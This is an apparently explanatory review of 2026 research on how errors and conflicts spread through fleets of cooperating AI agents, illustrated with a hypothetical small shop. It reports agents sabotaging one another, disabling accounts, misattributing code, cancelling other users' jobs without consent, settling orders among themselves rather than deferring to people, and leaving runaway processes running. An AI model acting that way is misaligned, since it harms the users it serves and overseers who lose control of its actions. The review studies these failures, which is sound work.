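The measured survival rate was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to formatting, such as a gate failing to match "$71.2 billion" with "71.2B". But their other results point to a larger problem, that the gates missed the same errors. The first gate caught 75.4% and all three together caught only 76.9%, so 23.1% of errors passed every gate, more than twice what the product predicts. The final survival rate was lower than 23.1% because some errors disappear without being caught by a gate, for example when the writer leaves a number out. The formula has no term for this, although 39% of errors disappeared in runs without gates.

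The 89.3% figure also overstates how hard errors in prose are to catch, because the percentages for all three gates are shares of the original 346 errors, including those that earlier gates had already removed. Only about 85 errors were still in the text when the third gate ran, and it flagged 37 of them, or roughly 43%. Errors do become harder to catch, but by less than the three published figures suggest.

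Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. Without checks, 60.7% of the errors survived, compared with 58.4% with one check at the end and 16.2% with gates at every handoff. But the final check could only report errors, because no agent came after it to correct them, so the comparison mixes the effect of timing with the effect of being able to correct errors. All the gates also had reference data, which a real fleet often lacks.

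It is still sensible to follow their advice and check a fact before anyone calculates with it or writes it into shared memory. In the shop, that means checking Triage's record against the customer's email before Triage posts its note. The escape rates won't transfer, because they come from financial filings, a strict four-step line and models that were already old in 2026. Singh and Pawar also did not test errors smaller than 5%, which a gate that tolerates a 2% difference would catch less often.

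### Predicting the whole from each agent

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, propose a method for predicting how a whole fleet of agents will behave from separate tests of each agent. In this method, called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), they run the same task twice, once normally and once with an inserted error. A judge model then scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output changed in factual error, hallucination, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance.

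For each agent v, the method fits two tables of non-negative numbers to these scores:

- input change = Aᵥ × (changes in the original source and in the messages the agent receives)
- output change = Mᵥ × input change

To predict the effect across the whole fleet, the method multiplies these tables along each path from the error to the final answer, then adds the results. Suppose, on a single scale, that a change of 1 in Triage's note directly changes Billing's output by 0.4. Suppose the same change also shifts Reporter's summary by 0.5, and that a change of 1 in the summary changes Billing's output by 0.2. The total effect on Billing is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If agents send messages back and forth, the method treats each turn as a separate step, so there are no endless loops and no threshold.

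The main assumption is that responses are proportional, so doubling the input change doubles the output change. That seems doubtful for an agent that ignores a small discrepancy but stops work at a large one. Yu and colleagues present proportionality as an approximation and show how the unexplained part of each agent's response accumulates in the final prediction.

They tested it on question-answering with six team structures and three Qwen models, and ranked the test conditions by how strongly an error changed the final output. The predicted and measured rankings had a mean correlation of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.47 for direct regression, which predicts the final change from the original error and ignores the steps between. REPA was only slightly better than direct regression at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.23 compared with 0.25,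 on scores from 0 to 1.

The same pattern appears in ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark of 1,500 questions from ten subject areas and question sets. The mean rank correlation was 0.81, but the average error in size ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. An owner could use REPA to decide which of two arrangements is more fragile, but not to estimate how much damage to expect.

Another weakness is that the main predictions used an early scoring method in which the judge model saw information about the inserted error, along with an instruction to ignore it. Yu and colleagues later checked their judge against two stronger models and found good agreement on factual errors (0.87) and weaker agreement on hallucinations (0.60). They acknowledge that this check doesn't validate the earlier scores.

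In their experiments, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent that read the task received the same false information, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it.

### Adding tools and credentials

The three models need different measurements and answer different questions.

| Model | What an owner must measure | What it predicts |
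|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Who reads whom, and how often agents adopt and drop a claim | The share of agents that hold one false claim in each round |
| Singh and Pawar | How many errors pass each check in a fixed sequence | The share of errors that reach the final output |
| Yu and colleagues | Each agent's input and output in paired runs, about 100 per agent | Which arrangements and entry points are most sensitive to error |

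The model from Xie and colleagues fits the shop best because the shop's agents read one mailbox in no fixed order. REPA would need paired runs of real refunds, and the owner would have to repeat them whenever an agent's job or model changed. Yu and colleagues did not test workflows that use tools or change as they run.

All three models cover only text and leave out the effects of tools. In the model from Xie and colleagues, an agent recovers when it drops a false claim, but if Billing realises its mistake on Tuesday, the $1,050 has still left the account. An agent whose credentials give it wide access can also disable the checks that the models rely on, by rewriting a gate's reference data. The models also omit shared state, such as a refund limit that, once exhausted, can block a payment even if no agent has adopted a false claim.

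A model of adoption can still improve on the earlier bound, under which Triage's mistake could affect all 12 of the shop's permissions even with separate tokens. In the four-agent calculation, an average of 1.3 other agents adopt the error when the spread number is 0.9. Each agent holds three permissions, so Triage and the agents that adopt its error hold about 7 of the 12 on average. When the spread number is 1.44, the average is 9.5. These averages overstate the damage, because an agent that believes a wrong refund figure will misuse only the permissions that involve refunds. They also depend on the assumed 0.6 chance of adoption, which the owner would have to measure.

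## Experiments that plant an error in one agent

Researchers test how readily agents adopt each other's mistakes by planting an error in one agent, letting the others carry on, and comparing the outcome with runs that have no planted error. Engineers call this fault injection. In ordinary software, the planted fault is often a crash or a lost message, which the system can detect. Among agents, it can also be a sentence that reads well but is false, like Triage's note that a refund of $1,050 is due.

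### Orders to trust another agent

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted 15 kinds of fault in three existing multi-agent systems. MetaGPT writes short programs (164 tasks), Table-Critic answers questions about tables (400 tasks), and Camel shops on a simulated website (251 tasks). Each system ran once with GPT-5 and once with DeepSeek-V3, an older and weaker model. A system's robustness score is the share of the tasks it solves without faults that it still solves with a fault planted.

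The best-known result comes from a fault called Blind Trust. In Table-Critic, one agent answers the question, a judge checks the answer, and a third agent corrects it if the judge objects. The experimenters rewrote the judge's standing instructions so that it had to trust the first agent unconditionally, then put errors into that agent's reasoning. GPT-5 scored 6.32% (22 of 348 tasks) and DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.61% (221 of 313). GPT-5's judge nearly always followed the instruction and let the errors through, while DeepSeek-V3's judge often ignored it and objected.

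Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, calls this the most provocative finding in the study and concludes that designers want agents that can question what they receive. The advice is sensible, but these two figures support it only weakly. Both come from Table-Critic alone, which Meiklejohn doesn't mention. In MetaGPT and Camel, Blind Trust reduced the score to 0% with either model. The order to trust was also part of the judge's own instructions, so the test mostly measures obedience to whoever runs the system, and an agent that ignores that order may ignore good ones too. In the shop, the equivalent would be the owner telling Billing to pay whatever Triage writes.

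When Jia and colleagues replaced true facts with plausible false ones in MetaGPT but left the instructions unchanged, the stronger model, GPT-5, scored 45% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 23%. MetaGPT keeps all messages in a pool that every agent can read, and GPT-5 more often compared what it had received with the original task. In Camel, which has no such pool, the stronger model made little difference. The pool also helped when the fault removed essential information from a plan. In that case, MetaGPT scored above 90% and Camel about 67%.

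So a shared record can expose an error as well as spread it, if the original is still there and somebody looks at it. But even GPT-5, with the whole record available, failed more than half of its tasks because of false facts.

### Too much trust and too little

Anthropic published two tests in August 2026 of how Claude models treat other agents when nobody tells them whom to trust. In the first, an agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it knows only through reports from four scripted programs called scouts. One scout lies at a fixed rate about facts that matter to the decision. The scouts' reports partly overlap, so a lie will eventually contradict an honest report, but the agent gets no warning that a scout might be unreliable.

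Anthropic varied how often the scout lied and measured the share of correct decisions. Mythos 5 stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models fell to 62% as the lies became more frequent. Newer models generally did better, and the models ranked in the same order in four scenarios. Anthropic does not give the number of runs, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

The scouts' overlapping reports made it possible to catch the liar. Billing would not catch the error by comparing Triage's note with the altered order, because the two agree.

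In the second test, which needs the opposite skill, four agents discuss a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire, and then vote. The facts they all know favour the wrong option, and only one agent knows each of the facts needed to identify the right one. In 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing, because the shared evidence was misleading. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

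In the shop, this would happen if Reporter had seen the customer's original request for $105 while the other three agents had all read $1,050. The group could still get it wrong if Reporter didn't realise that this mattered and say so, or if the others didn't take one dissenter seriously. Meiklejohn describes another obstacle, which appeared in the 1,620 experiments of a benchmark called Silo-Bench. Its agents exchanged the right information but failed to combine it into a correct answer. That can't be the main problem in Anthropic's test, since a single agent combined the facts easily.

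Anthropic argues that telling agents to doubt every colleague would help against a lying scout, but would also make the group more likely to dismiss the one member who is right. Mythos 5 did best in both tests, so models can get better at judging evidence without just becoming more suspicious.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, is more pessimistic about stronger models. It reports that large models reach near-total agreement and correct almost no errors, while small models stay more independent. It attributes this to capable models writing more persuasive justifications, which makes other agents more likely to defer. Both accounts may be right. Anthropic's lying scout is exposed because it contradicts other scouts, but when nobody contradicts a well-argued mistake, the next agent has little reason to object.

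### A second route for the evidence

A team's organisation may matter more than the model it uses. Jia and colleagues report that AutoInject, an earlier tool for planting errors, showed that the spread of faults depends on a team's structure. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a much larger scale, with more than 29,000 runs. They used DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models on 100 tasks, including shopping, website administration, software repair and office work.

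Instead of making an agent reason badly, they damaged the messages between agents. Some messages never arrived, some came late or out of date, some had parts missing, and some carried altered content. The experimenters also varied the team's structure:

- In the sequential team, a planner instructs a worker, a verifier checks the worker's evidence, and a final agent decides.
- In the hierarchical team, one supervisor delegates the work and then checks the evidence and decides.
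- The flat team is the sequential one with an extra connection, which sends the worker's evidence straight to the agent that decides.

The fault took effect in 15,882 runs of the main experiment, and about 80% of those runs failed. The flat team succeeded in 53.0% of its faulty runs, compared with 3.3% for the sequential team and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. In a matched set of 1,408 cases, switching to the flat structure turned between 19% and 27% of failures into successes, compared with at most 4.5% for switching to another model.

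The extra connection had a built-in advantage because it carried a copy of the evidence from before the fault. Zhou and colleagues found that recovery fails when the same fault reaches every available route.

Agents can also recover by going back to the tool for more data. In the website administration tasks, the experimenters deleted some of a tool's results before the agents received them. In 110 such runs with DeepSeek, 82 teams later fetched another table from the site, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 that didn't fetch one failed. But when the experimenters deleted results at the final handover of evidence, no team in the matched runs went back to the tool, and every sequential and hierarchical team failed.

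Among 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning the team carried on without any immediate rejection or stop. The share was 76.2% for messages with parts missing and 26.3% for messages with altered content. None of the failures was silent when the final evidence didn't arrive. An agent waiting for a message can't continue without it, but it can continue with an incomplete one.

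The scoring makes these failures look somewhat worse than they were. For some tasks, a run counted as a success only if it ended with both the right answer and the expected evidence. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence, so the run counted as a failure even though its final answer was correct.

### Longer chains and mixed models

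Adding agents to a chain could create more chances to repeat a mistake or to fix it. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent read the question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own. The design also lists planted errors and chains of five and seven agents, but the published results cover only mistakes the models made on their own in the two- and three-agent chains.

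The main measure was a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where a lower score means fewer unsupported claims. To calculate it, the researchers split each answer into individual claims, compared them with reference facts, and combined the result with a model's judgement. In chains of two agents, the score fell from 0.413 for the first agent to 0.345 for the last. In chains of three, it fell from 0.422 to 0.272.

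The third agent was also a different model, so these runs don't establish that a third agent removes errors. The averages for each model and position show that GPT-5.3 always came first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. LLaMA-3-70B may simply write answers that score well on this measure.

A separate comparison of all six orders helps separate the two effects. Chains that ended with LLaMA-3-70B scored 0.263 and 0.271, and those that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it went first, so its score improved by about 0.09 when it had two earlier answers to read. That is a little over half of the 0.15 drop in the main three-agent chains. The rest probably reflects which model wrote the final answer.

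Factual accuracy in the three-agent chains fell from 0.789 to 0.769, even though the answers contained fewer unsupported claims. Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next and found that agents corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4% and left 21.3% of the hallucinations in place. They made 7.3% worse and deleted 11.4%, so an agent can lower the score for unsupported claims by saying less. In another 3.8% of cases, an agent spoiled or removed a true claim.

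These results look much more encouraging than those of Xie and colleagues, whose planted claim spread down similar chains one agent at a time. At least part of the difference comes from the tasks. A model can use its training to correct an earlier answer about photosynthesis, but that training doesn't include how much a particular customer asked for. LLaMA-3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 also date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how the agents a shop would use now would perform.

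### What "amplified 17.2 times" measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the widely repeated claim that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a central coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. The researchers did not plant any errors. The 2026 revision compares 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six task sets include financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft, with 20 to 100 tasks for each combination. Teams and single agents had equal computing budgets.

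Kim and colleagues define the 17.2 as a "trace-level" factor, an estimate of the extra computational work that coordination failures cause, based on the text that agents produce during a run. It does not mean that independent agents made 17 times as many mistakes. They put a separate "task-level" factor, the team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The last column of this table gives slightly lower figures, calculated from their average success rates.

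| Team structure | Trace-level factor | Tasks failed | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |
| Coordinator plus messages between agents | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 |

The agents that Kim and colleagues call "independent" never read each other's work, and a program joins their answers end to end without comparing them. One agent's error can therefore reach the combined answer, but it can't mislead another agent. Kim and colleagues' breakdown of errors accordingly records no coordination failures for these agents, which makes it hard to tell what their factor of 17.2 measures. In the statistical model of performance, the trace-level factor had no detectable effect of its own once the other measures were included.

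Some evidence still favours checking. Teams that used a coordinator or debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while independent agents made 4.6% more. Independent agents left out necessary context in 24.1% of cases, compared with 8.3% for teams with a coordinator. But the benefit depended heavily on the task. Compared with a single agent, a team with a coordinator had an 81% higher success rate in financial analysis, where agents could research different aspects at once, but only half the success rate in Minecraft planning, where each step depended on the one before.

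### Missing and mistaken checks

Experiments with planted errors show what a check does in a prepared case, but not how often teams lack one. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied failures that nobody had planted. They examined 150 traces, or step-by-step records of runs, to build a classification of failures called MAST. Their full collection has more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. According to Meiklejohn's summary of the results, these frameworks failed between 41% and 87% of the time.

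MAST has 14 types of failure. Missing or incomplete checks accounted for 8.2% of the failures, and checks that reached the wrong result for 9.1%. Stopping too early, which MAST also classifies as a verification failure, accounted for another 6.2%, bringing the total to 23.5%. The most common type was repeating a step, at 15.7%.

These shares probably understate how much good checks could help. A run that failed because an agent misread its task is counted under that cause, even though a good final check might have caught the error. Adding a check against the task's overall goal improved results by 15.6%, and frameworks with a dedicated verifier had fewer failures. Withholding information and ignoring what another agent said together caused under 3% of failures, so the situation in Anthropic's voting test may be rare in ordinary work. However, the study first appeared in March 2025, and newer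 models may fail in different proportions.

### Text without accounts

Most of these experiments pass text between agents and score the final answer. Some give the agents tools, but only for test websites, practice repositories and simulated shops. None of the experiments varies what an agent's credential permits, so they can't measure how errors spread through access. In these experiments, an agent in Triage's position could repeat the wrong refund figure but had no real order to alter. Anthropic's test with three agents on one server is an exception.

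The scores also leave out what happens after a task fails. In Zhou and colleagues' shopping tasks, a run could count as a failure because a fault damaged the evidence of an action that had already succeeded. With a real account, the order would still stand, and a team that tried again might buy the same thing twice.

Because researchers plant the errors, the results also don't show how often an agent like Triage would misread an email. Most of the runs are short, and each new run starts without the messages from the last one. Triage's note, by contrast, stays in the mailbox all week, and Reporter finds it on Friday.

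## Experiments with shared machines, repositories and budgets

In one test, Anthropic gave contradictory instructions to three agents sharing a server. The agents were copies of the same Claude model, and each had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and administrator rights on a fourth machine, which ran a Python program. Anthropic told each agent to rewrite that program in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, none of the agents knew that the others existed. Anthropic watched them for four hours. It designed the test after seeing similar behaviour in real use.

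Each instruction was reasonable alone, but an agent that installed its own version got in the way of the other two. Every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and sabotaged them while protecting its own work. Some agents disabled the other agents' accounts, passed off their own code as another agent's, or wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' programs. The instructions conflicted, and the agents mistook that conflict for an attack. The owner of the small shop could set up the same conflict by telling Billing to hold large refunds for review and Triage to clear every refund within a day.

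Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted them by how the conflict ended. A conflict could end by force, when one agent locked the others out, by passivity, when all but one stopped taking part, or in a truce, when all three agreed on how to resolve it. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

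These figures show how the conflicts ended but don't measure the damage done before then. In some episodes, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 locked the others out, then restored their access and made peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better and can take forceful action faster.

In the better episodes, the agents realised that the others simply had conflicting orders. They removed their hostile code, wrote apologies and asked for a person to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers gave up their assignments. This ended the fight, but the people who gave the instructions should have decided the question.

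The agents had separate accounts on the server rather than one shared password, but every account had administrator rights. A company would create a similar setup by giving each agent its own administrator token. Anthropic did not repeat the test with ordinary accounts, so the test doesn't show how much damage narrower rights would have prevented. They would have prevented the lockouts, because an agent needed administrator rights to lock out another. But all three agents needed permission to replace the program, so they could still have overwritten each other's versions.

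### Copies that make the same choice

In an early version of another Anthropic experiment, 30 agents running the same model started building a game at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch called "mvp-game-loop".

A language model picks each piece of text at random, with probabilities that depend on the model and everything it has read so far. Copies with the same instructions and tools therefore have nearly the same probabilities. If one branch name has a 60% chance, about 18 of 30 agents will choose it without seeing the others' choices. People given the same task would bring different habits and memories to it. Starting together makes duplicate choices more likely, because the agents reach each decision at about the same moment, before any of them has left something the others could notice.

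Being able to talk to each other doesn't always help agents. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could message each other throughout.

Beaumaster and Schrater found that copies of a model often get the same questions wrong. When agents share a resource, even a choice that is reasonable for one agent can do harm if all of them make it. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

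A single program at that rate makes 108,000 requests an hour, so 22 of them would make 2.4 million in about an hour. Retrying a failed request is sensible for one agent, but when all the agents retry, more requests fail and each agent has more reason to keep trying. Anthropic does not report how many jobs the queue would have accepted under lighter traffic, so the result is better evidence of the volume of requests than of how much work was lost.

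A name conflict can also prevent duplicate work if it happens early enough. In a research prototype described by an engineer at Anthropic, parallel Claude agents claim a task by adding a small file named after it to the shared repository. If two agents try to claim the same task, Git forces the second to pick another before it has done any work. The files only stop agents from choosing the same task, though, and conflicts between their code remained frequent.

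Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to behave less alike than these did, because they will have different instructions and histories. The shop's four agents already have different jobs. They would behave most alike when they all face the same event, such as a payment service that stops responding.

### How much code gets merged

In the full version of the game experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a repository. As the groups grew, the share of pull requests that agents merged fell, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, agents on those two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests and merged few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents on newer models merged most of the pull requests they opened.

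Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview managed this largely by staying out of each other's files. Anthropic found that the typical agent on these models had written nearly all of the code in the files it worked on. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a relatively large amount of shared code. The choice of model mattered much more than how Anthropic organised the agents, which got similar results whether they formed their own teams, had assigned roles or worked under a "CEO".

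The share of merged changes is a crude measure because a merged change may still be bad, and every group's game was poor. Working in separate files also doesn't prevent the mismatch Hall describes, in which one file calls an API that somebody has changed in another.

Sharing caused less trouble when the agents didn't depend on each other's work. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, with a shared forum for coordination. An agent that missed a flaw didn't damage the others' searches. Agents running Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, only 12 of which were also found by agents working alone in assigned parts of the code.

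### One agent per user, or one for everybody

In the server test, the agents' goals were flatly incompatible. Paliskara and colleagues studied a milder conflict, in which each agent works for a different person and a good compromise exists. They compared teams of this kind with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone. Their 77 scenarios fall into four environments:

- In the budget environment, 4 to 16 researchers run overnight jobs on one allowance of tokens.
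- In the merge queue, four users each need a code change finished, tested and merged before a release, but they share one or two test machines.
- In the clinic, agents must fit urgent patients into a full calendar and rebook anyone they displace.
- In the personal assistant environment, agents for 4, 8 or 16 people fill a shared food order or arrange a joint booking, and one person has made a specific request.

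The experiments tested Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in every environment, two GPT-5.6 models in all but the merge queue, and Qwen3.8-max in the budget and clinic environments. The table gives the Claude results for teams whose agents could message each other.

| Environment and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
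| Merge queue: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| Personal assistant: request honoured | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

The gap in success rates depended on the model and on how information arrived. With GPT-5.6-sol, when the facts about a patient came in over several calls, the clinic coordinator succeeded 92.6% of the time and the team 56.9%. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the coordinator succeeded 96.8% of the time and the team 92.8%.

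In the budget environment, Sonnet 5 teams did better than the coordinator in 5 of 25 scenarios, and Qwen3.8-max teams did so in 7. The clinic comparison is also somewhat biased towards the coordinator, because Paliskara and colleagues screened the scenarios during development for ones that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle. They are releasing 74 of the scenarios, all except the merge queue, as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

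### The shared budget

In one budget scenario, four users' jobs need 288 million tokens, but the allowance is 100 million. Every job starts automatically within 25 minutes and takes 15 hours. Together the jobs use about 320,000 tokens a minute, so if nobody steps in, the allowance runs out after a little over five hours, when every job is about a third done. Unfinished work earns nothing. The problem spreads through shared state even though nobody made a false claim or did anything forbidden, since each user only asked for their own work to run. Somebody has to cancel jobs early, and one user, whose work needs 90 million tokens, has said hers can wait until Friday.

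Teams often failed to do this. Without messages, they achieved only 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. Agents in larger teams were also less likely to act. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16. With GPT-5.6-sol, it fell from 82% to 25%.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Jones (2026) reports similar behaviour in teams that built software and wrote consulting proposals. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to check the whole system for safety failures, and more likely to ignore or explain away the failures they found. Jones attributes much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Putting one agent in charge of safety helped, but a group chat or mutual criticism did not reliably help.

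In the budget test, any agent could also cancel any job, because the tool did not check who owned it, although a log recorded who cancelled it. GPT and Qwen agents stopped other users' jobs without asking or telling them an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. All the agents had the same permission, so they differed only in how they used it. A Claude model judged whether an owner had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.

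Runs with these takeovers usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, probably because the takeover freed part of the budget. An ownership check would have protected each user's jobs but might have lowered the group's total, though Paliskara and colleagues did not test one. They also did not compare separate identities with a shared login, so the result can't show what sharing a credential adds to the risk.

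The researchers also tested a team leader with no jobs of its own. In one version only the leader could change jobs, and in the other it gave directions while every agent kept its permissions. Both versions beat leaderless teams at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. So a team can improve a great deal without any agent losing permissions, as long as one agent clearly has the final say.

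When leaders were told to rank jobs strictly by value, their teams even outscored the coordinator in groups of four and eight. That comparison is not quite fair, because the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone." The researchers also discarded many runs because of API errors, including 121 of 200 for four-user Sonnet 5 teams in which only a leader with the strict ranking instructions could change jobs.

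### Priorities and procedures

Adding a leader without clear priorities can make a team perform worse. In the hardest merge-queue scenario, four changes needed 130 minutes on the only test machine, and the release was 105 minutes away. Opus 5 teams achieved 65% of the best possible value without a leader, but only 38% with a leader who had no guidance. When everyone knew the release manager's order of priority and the leader immediately dropped the last change, the figure rose to 95%.

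Opus 5 didn't need the leader, since its agents reached 97% just by knowing the order. Adding a rule that the owner of the last change should stand down at once reduced this to 83%, but raised Sonnet 5 from 67% to 95%. Each variant had only four or five runs per scenario, so the exact figures are uncertain, but an instruction that helps one model may well hurt another.

Clinic teams mostly needed a firmer procedure. When the facts were scattered and Opus 5 failed to book a patient in time, some agent had all the facts by the end of the run in 80% of cases, and the agent that last handled the patient already had them in 57%. For four of the five models, teams that had only the shared calendar and patient notes did at least as well as teams that could also message each other.

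The researchers then told every agent not to send an urgent patient elsewhere, to act on information from other callers, and to make the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. Both rates were higher than the coordinator's, but the coordinator did not get these instructions.

### Orders placed before the messages arrived

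Group orders often failed because of timing. In one scenario, four colleagues share a dinner budget of $92. Darius, who has celiac disease, has left a note asking the others not to spend the budget on costlier certified gluten-free dishes for him, because two plain gluten-free sides will do. His agent can tell the other agents, but each agent receives messages only when its current turn ends, and it may place the order before then.

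Across all the scenarios, the ordering agent had been sent the request in 94–99% of completed team runs, but had seen it before ordering in only 47–67%. It honoured the request 56–68% of the time when it had seen it and 19–36% of the time when it hadn't. Here a true message arrives too late, so the agent acts on outdated information about what the group wants, whereas Triage's note did harm because Billing read it.

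The most useful single fix was a check in the ordering service that blocked an order while the agent had unread messages. When the researchers repeated failed runs unchanged, 45.5% of the Opus 5 runs and 30.3% of the Sonnet 5 runs succeeded. With the check, 73.1% and 62.3% succeeded. When each agent also had to confirm its own user's items and could attach notes to them, the rates were 78.9% and 72.0%. Giving one lead agent the sole right to place the order made almost no difference. The researchers repeated only failed runs, so they could not tell whether the check would make some successful runs fail, for instance by delaying an order past its 21-minute deadline.

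Written rules were less effective than the check. House rules, including one against changing another person's items without permission, raised the share of honoured requests from 44% to 58% with Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% with Sonnet 5. But an agent still made an edit that violated the request in 73% of Opus 5 runs and 58% of Sonnet 5 runs. More than 90% of such edits to another user's items came before any message from that user's agent.

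Paliskara and colleagues also had the service enforce the rule, so that only a person's own agent could remove that person's items. Unlike giving one lead agent the sole right to act, this lets every agent remove items, but only its own user's. The researchers tried it on only about half of the scenarios. The rule also covers only removals. The dinner Darius asked for leaves ten cents of the $92 unspent, so another agent could still keep his food out of the order by adding a drink for its own user first.

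## Agent fleets observed at work

The agents in the dinner test had 21 minutes to place one order. In three other projects, people gave agents computers and working channels, let them run for hours, weeks or months, and recorded what happened.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports on six agents that twenty researchers tested for two weeks in February 2026. In September 2026, Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a case study of 100 agents that worked on one set of mathematical problems. AI Village, which the research group AI Digest runs, began in April 2025.

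| | Agents of Chaos | DeepMind swarm | AI Village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 6 | 100 | 4 at first, later 27 |
| Length | Two weeks | About an hour and a half | Since April 2025, two to eight hours a day |
| Separate for each agent | Virtual machine, email account | Place to run code | Computer, email account |
| Shared | Two chat servers | Message board, library of solutions, set of problems | Group chat, documents |
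| People's part | Gave most of the instructions, many of them deceptive | Set the task, then left the agents alone | Set the goals, and could join the chat until mid-2025 |

These projects are weak evidence about how mistakes spread through shared access, because none was designed to test a shared login. They are better evidence of what still spreads when every agent has its own machine. Their logs record which agent wrote what and when, so an observer can trace a false claim from one agent to the next.

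Most of the episodes happened once, with no control group, so nobody knows how often they would happen again. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky calls the Village "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment". Shapira and colleagues set out to find weaknesses, not to measure how common they are.

### A loop that lasted an hour

The six agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to chat, memory files and tools. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and shared one server on the chat service Discord. Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6 and shared a second Discord server. Each agent could run any command on its own virtual machine and rewrite its own standing instructions. The project's leaders encouraged the researchers to try to break the agents. Scheduled tasks often failed to run,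 so most of what the agents did began with a message from a person.

The study's best-known loop, between Ash and Flux, kept going because a person stepped in every few messages. Before this was known, the two seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took Flux down.

The researchers then tried to create a real loop. One of them told Ash and Flux to answer each other's posts with a thought and a follow-up question. The two agents began designing a protocol for coordinating, and Flux scheduled a job that would check for messages from Ash indefinitely.

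The first version of the study reports that this exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The web version of *Agents of Chaos*, which links the case to its raw logs, reports that it lasted about one hour on 8 February, after which the agents stopped their own scheduled jobs. The shorter figure is more trustworthy because the team used Claude Code to check the text against the logs while building the site, according to the project's home page (Shapira, 2026). Nine days is exactly the time from 8 February to the study's last day, so the first version may have assumed that the exchange was still running.

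Even 60,000 tokens would have been a small amount, about what Xie and colleagues' strictest message checks used per usable result.

In another test, a researcher asked Ash to keep watching a file for changes. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash listed the problems, including wasted resources and programs that would be hard to stop, but left the two running. In the shop, a program like this could use up a shared quota long after everyone had forgotten the request.

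Flux also mistook its own earlier Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself, and posted its source code publicly so that the two could compare. Ash described the mistake correctly but didn't step in, and Flux resolved it after about six minutes. The shop's agents would be more prone to confusion about who wrote a message, since all four send mail from the same address.

### One message to everyone

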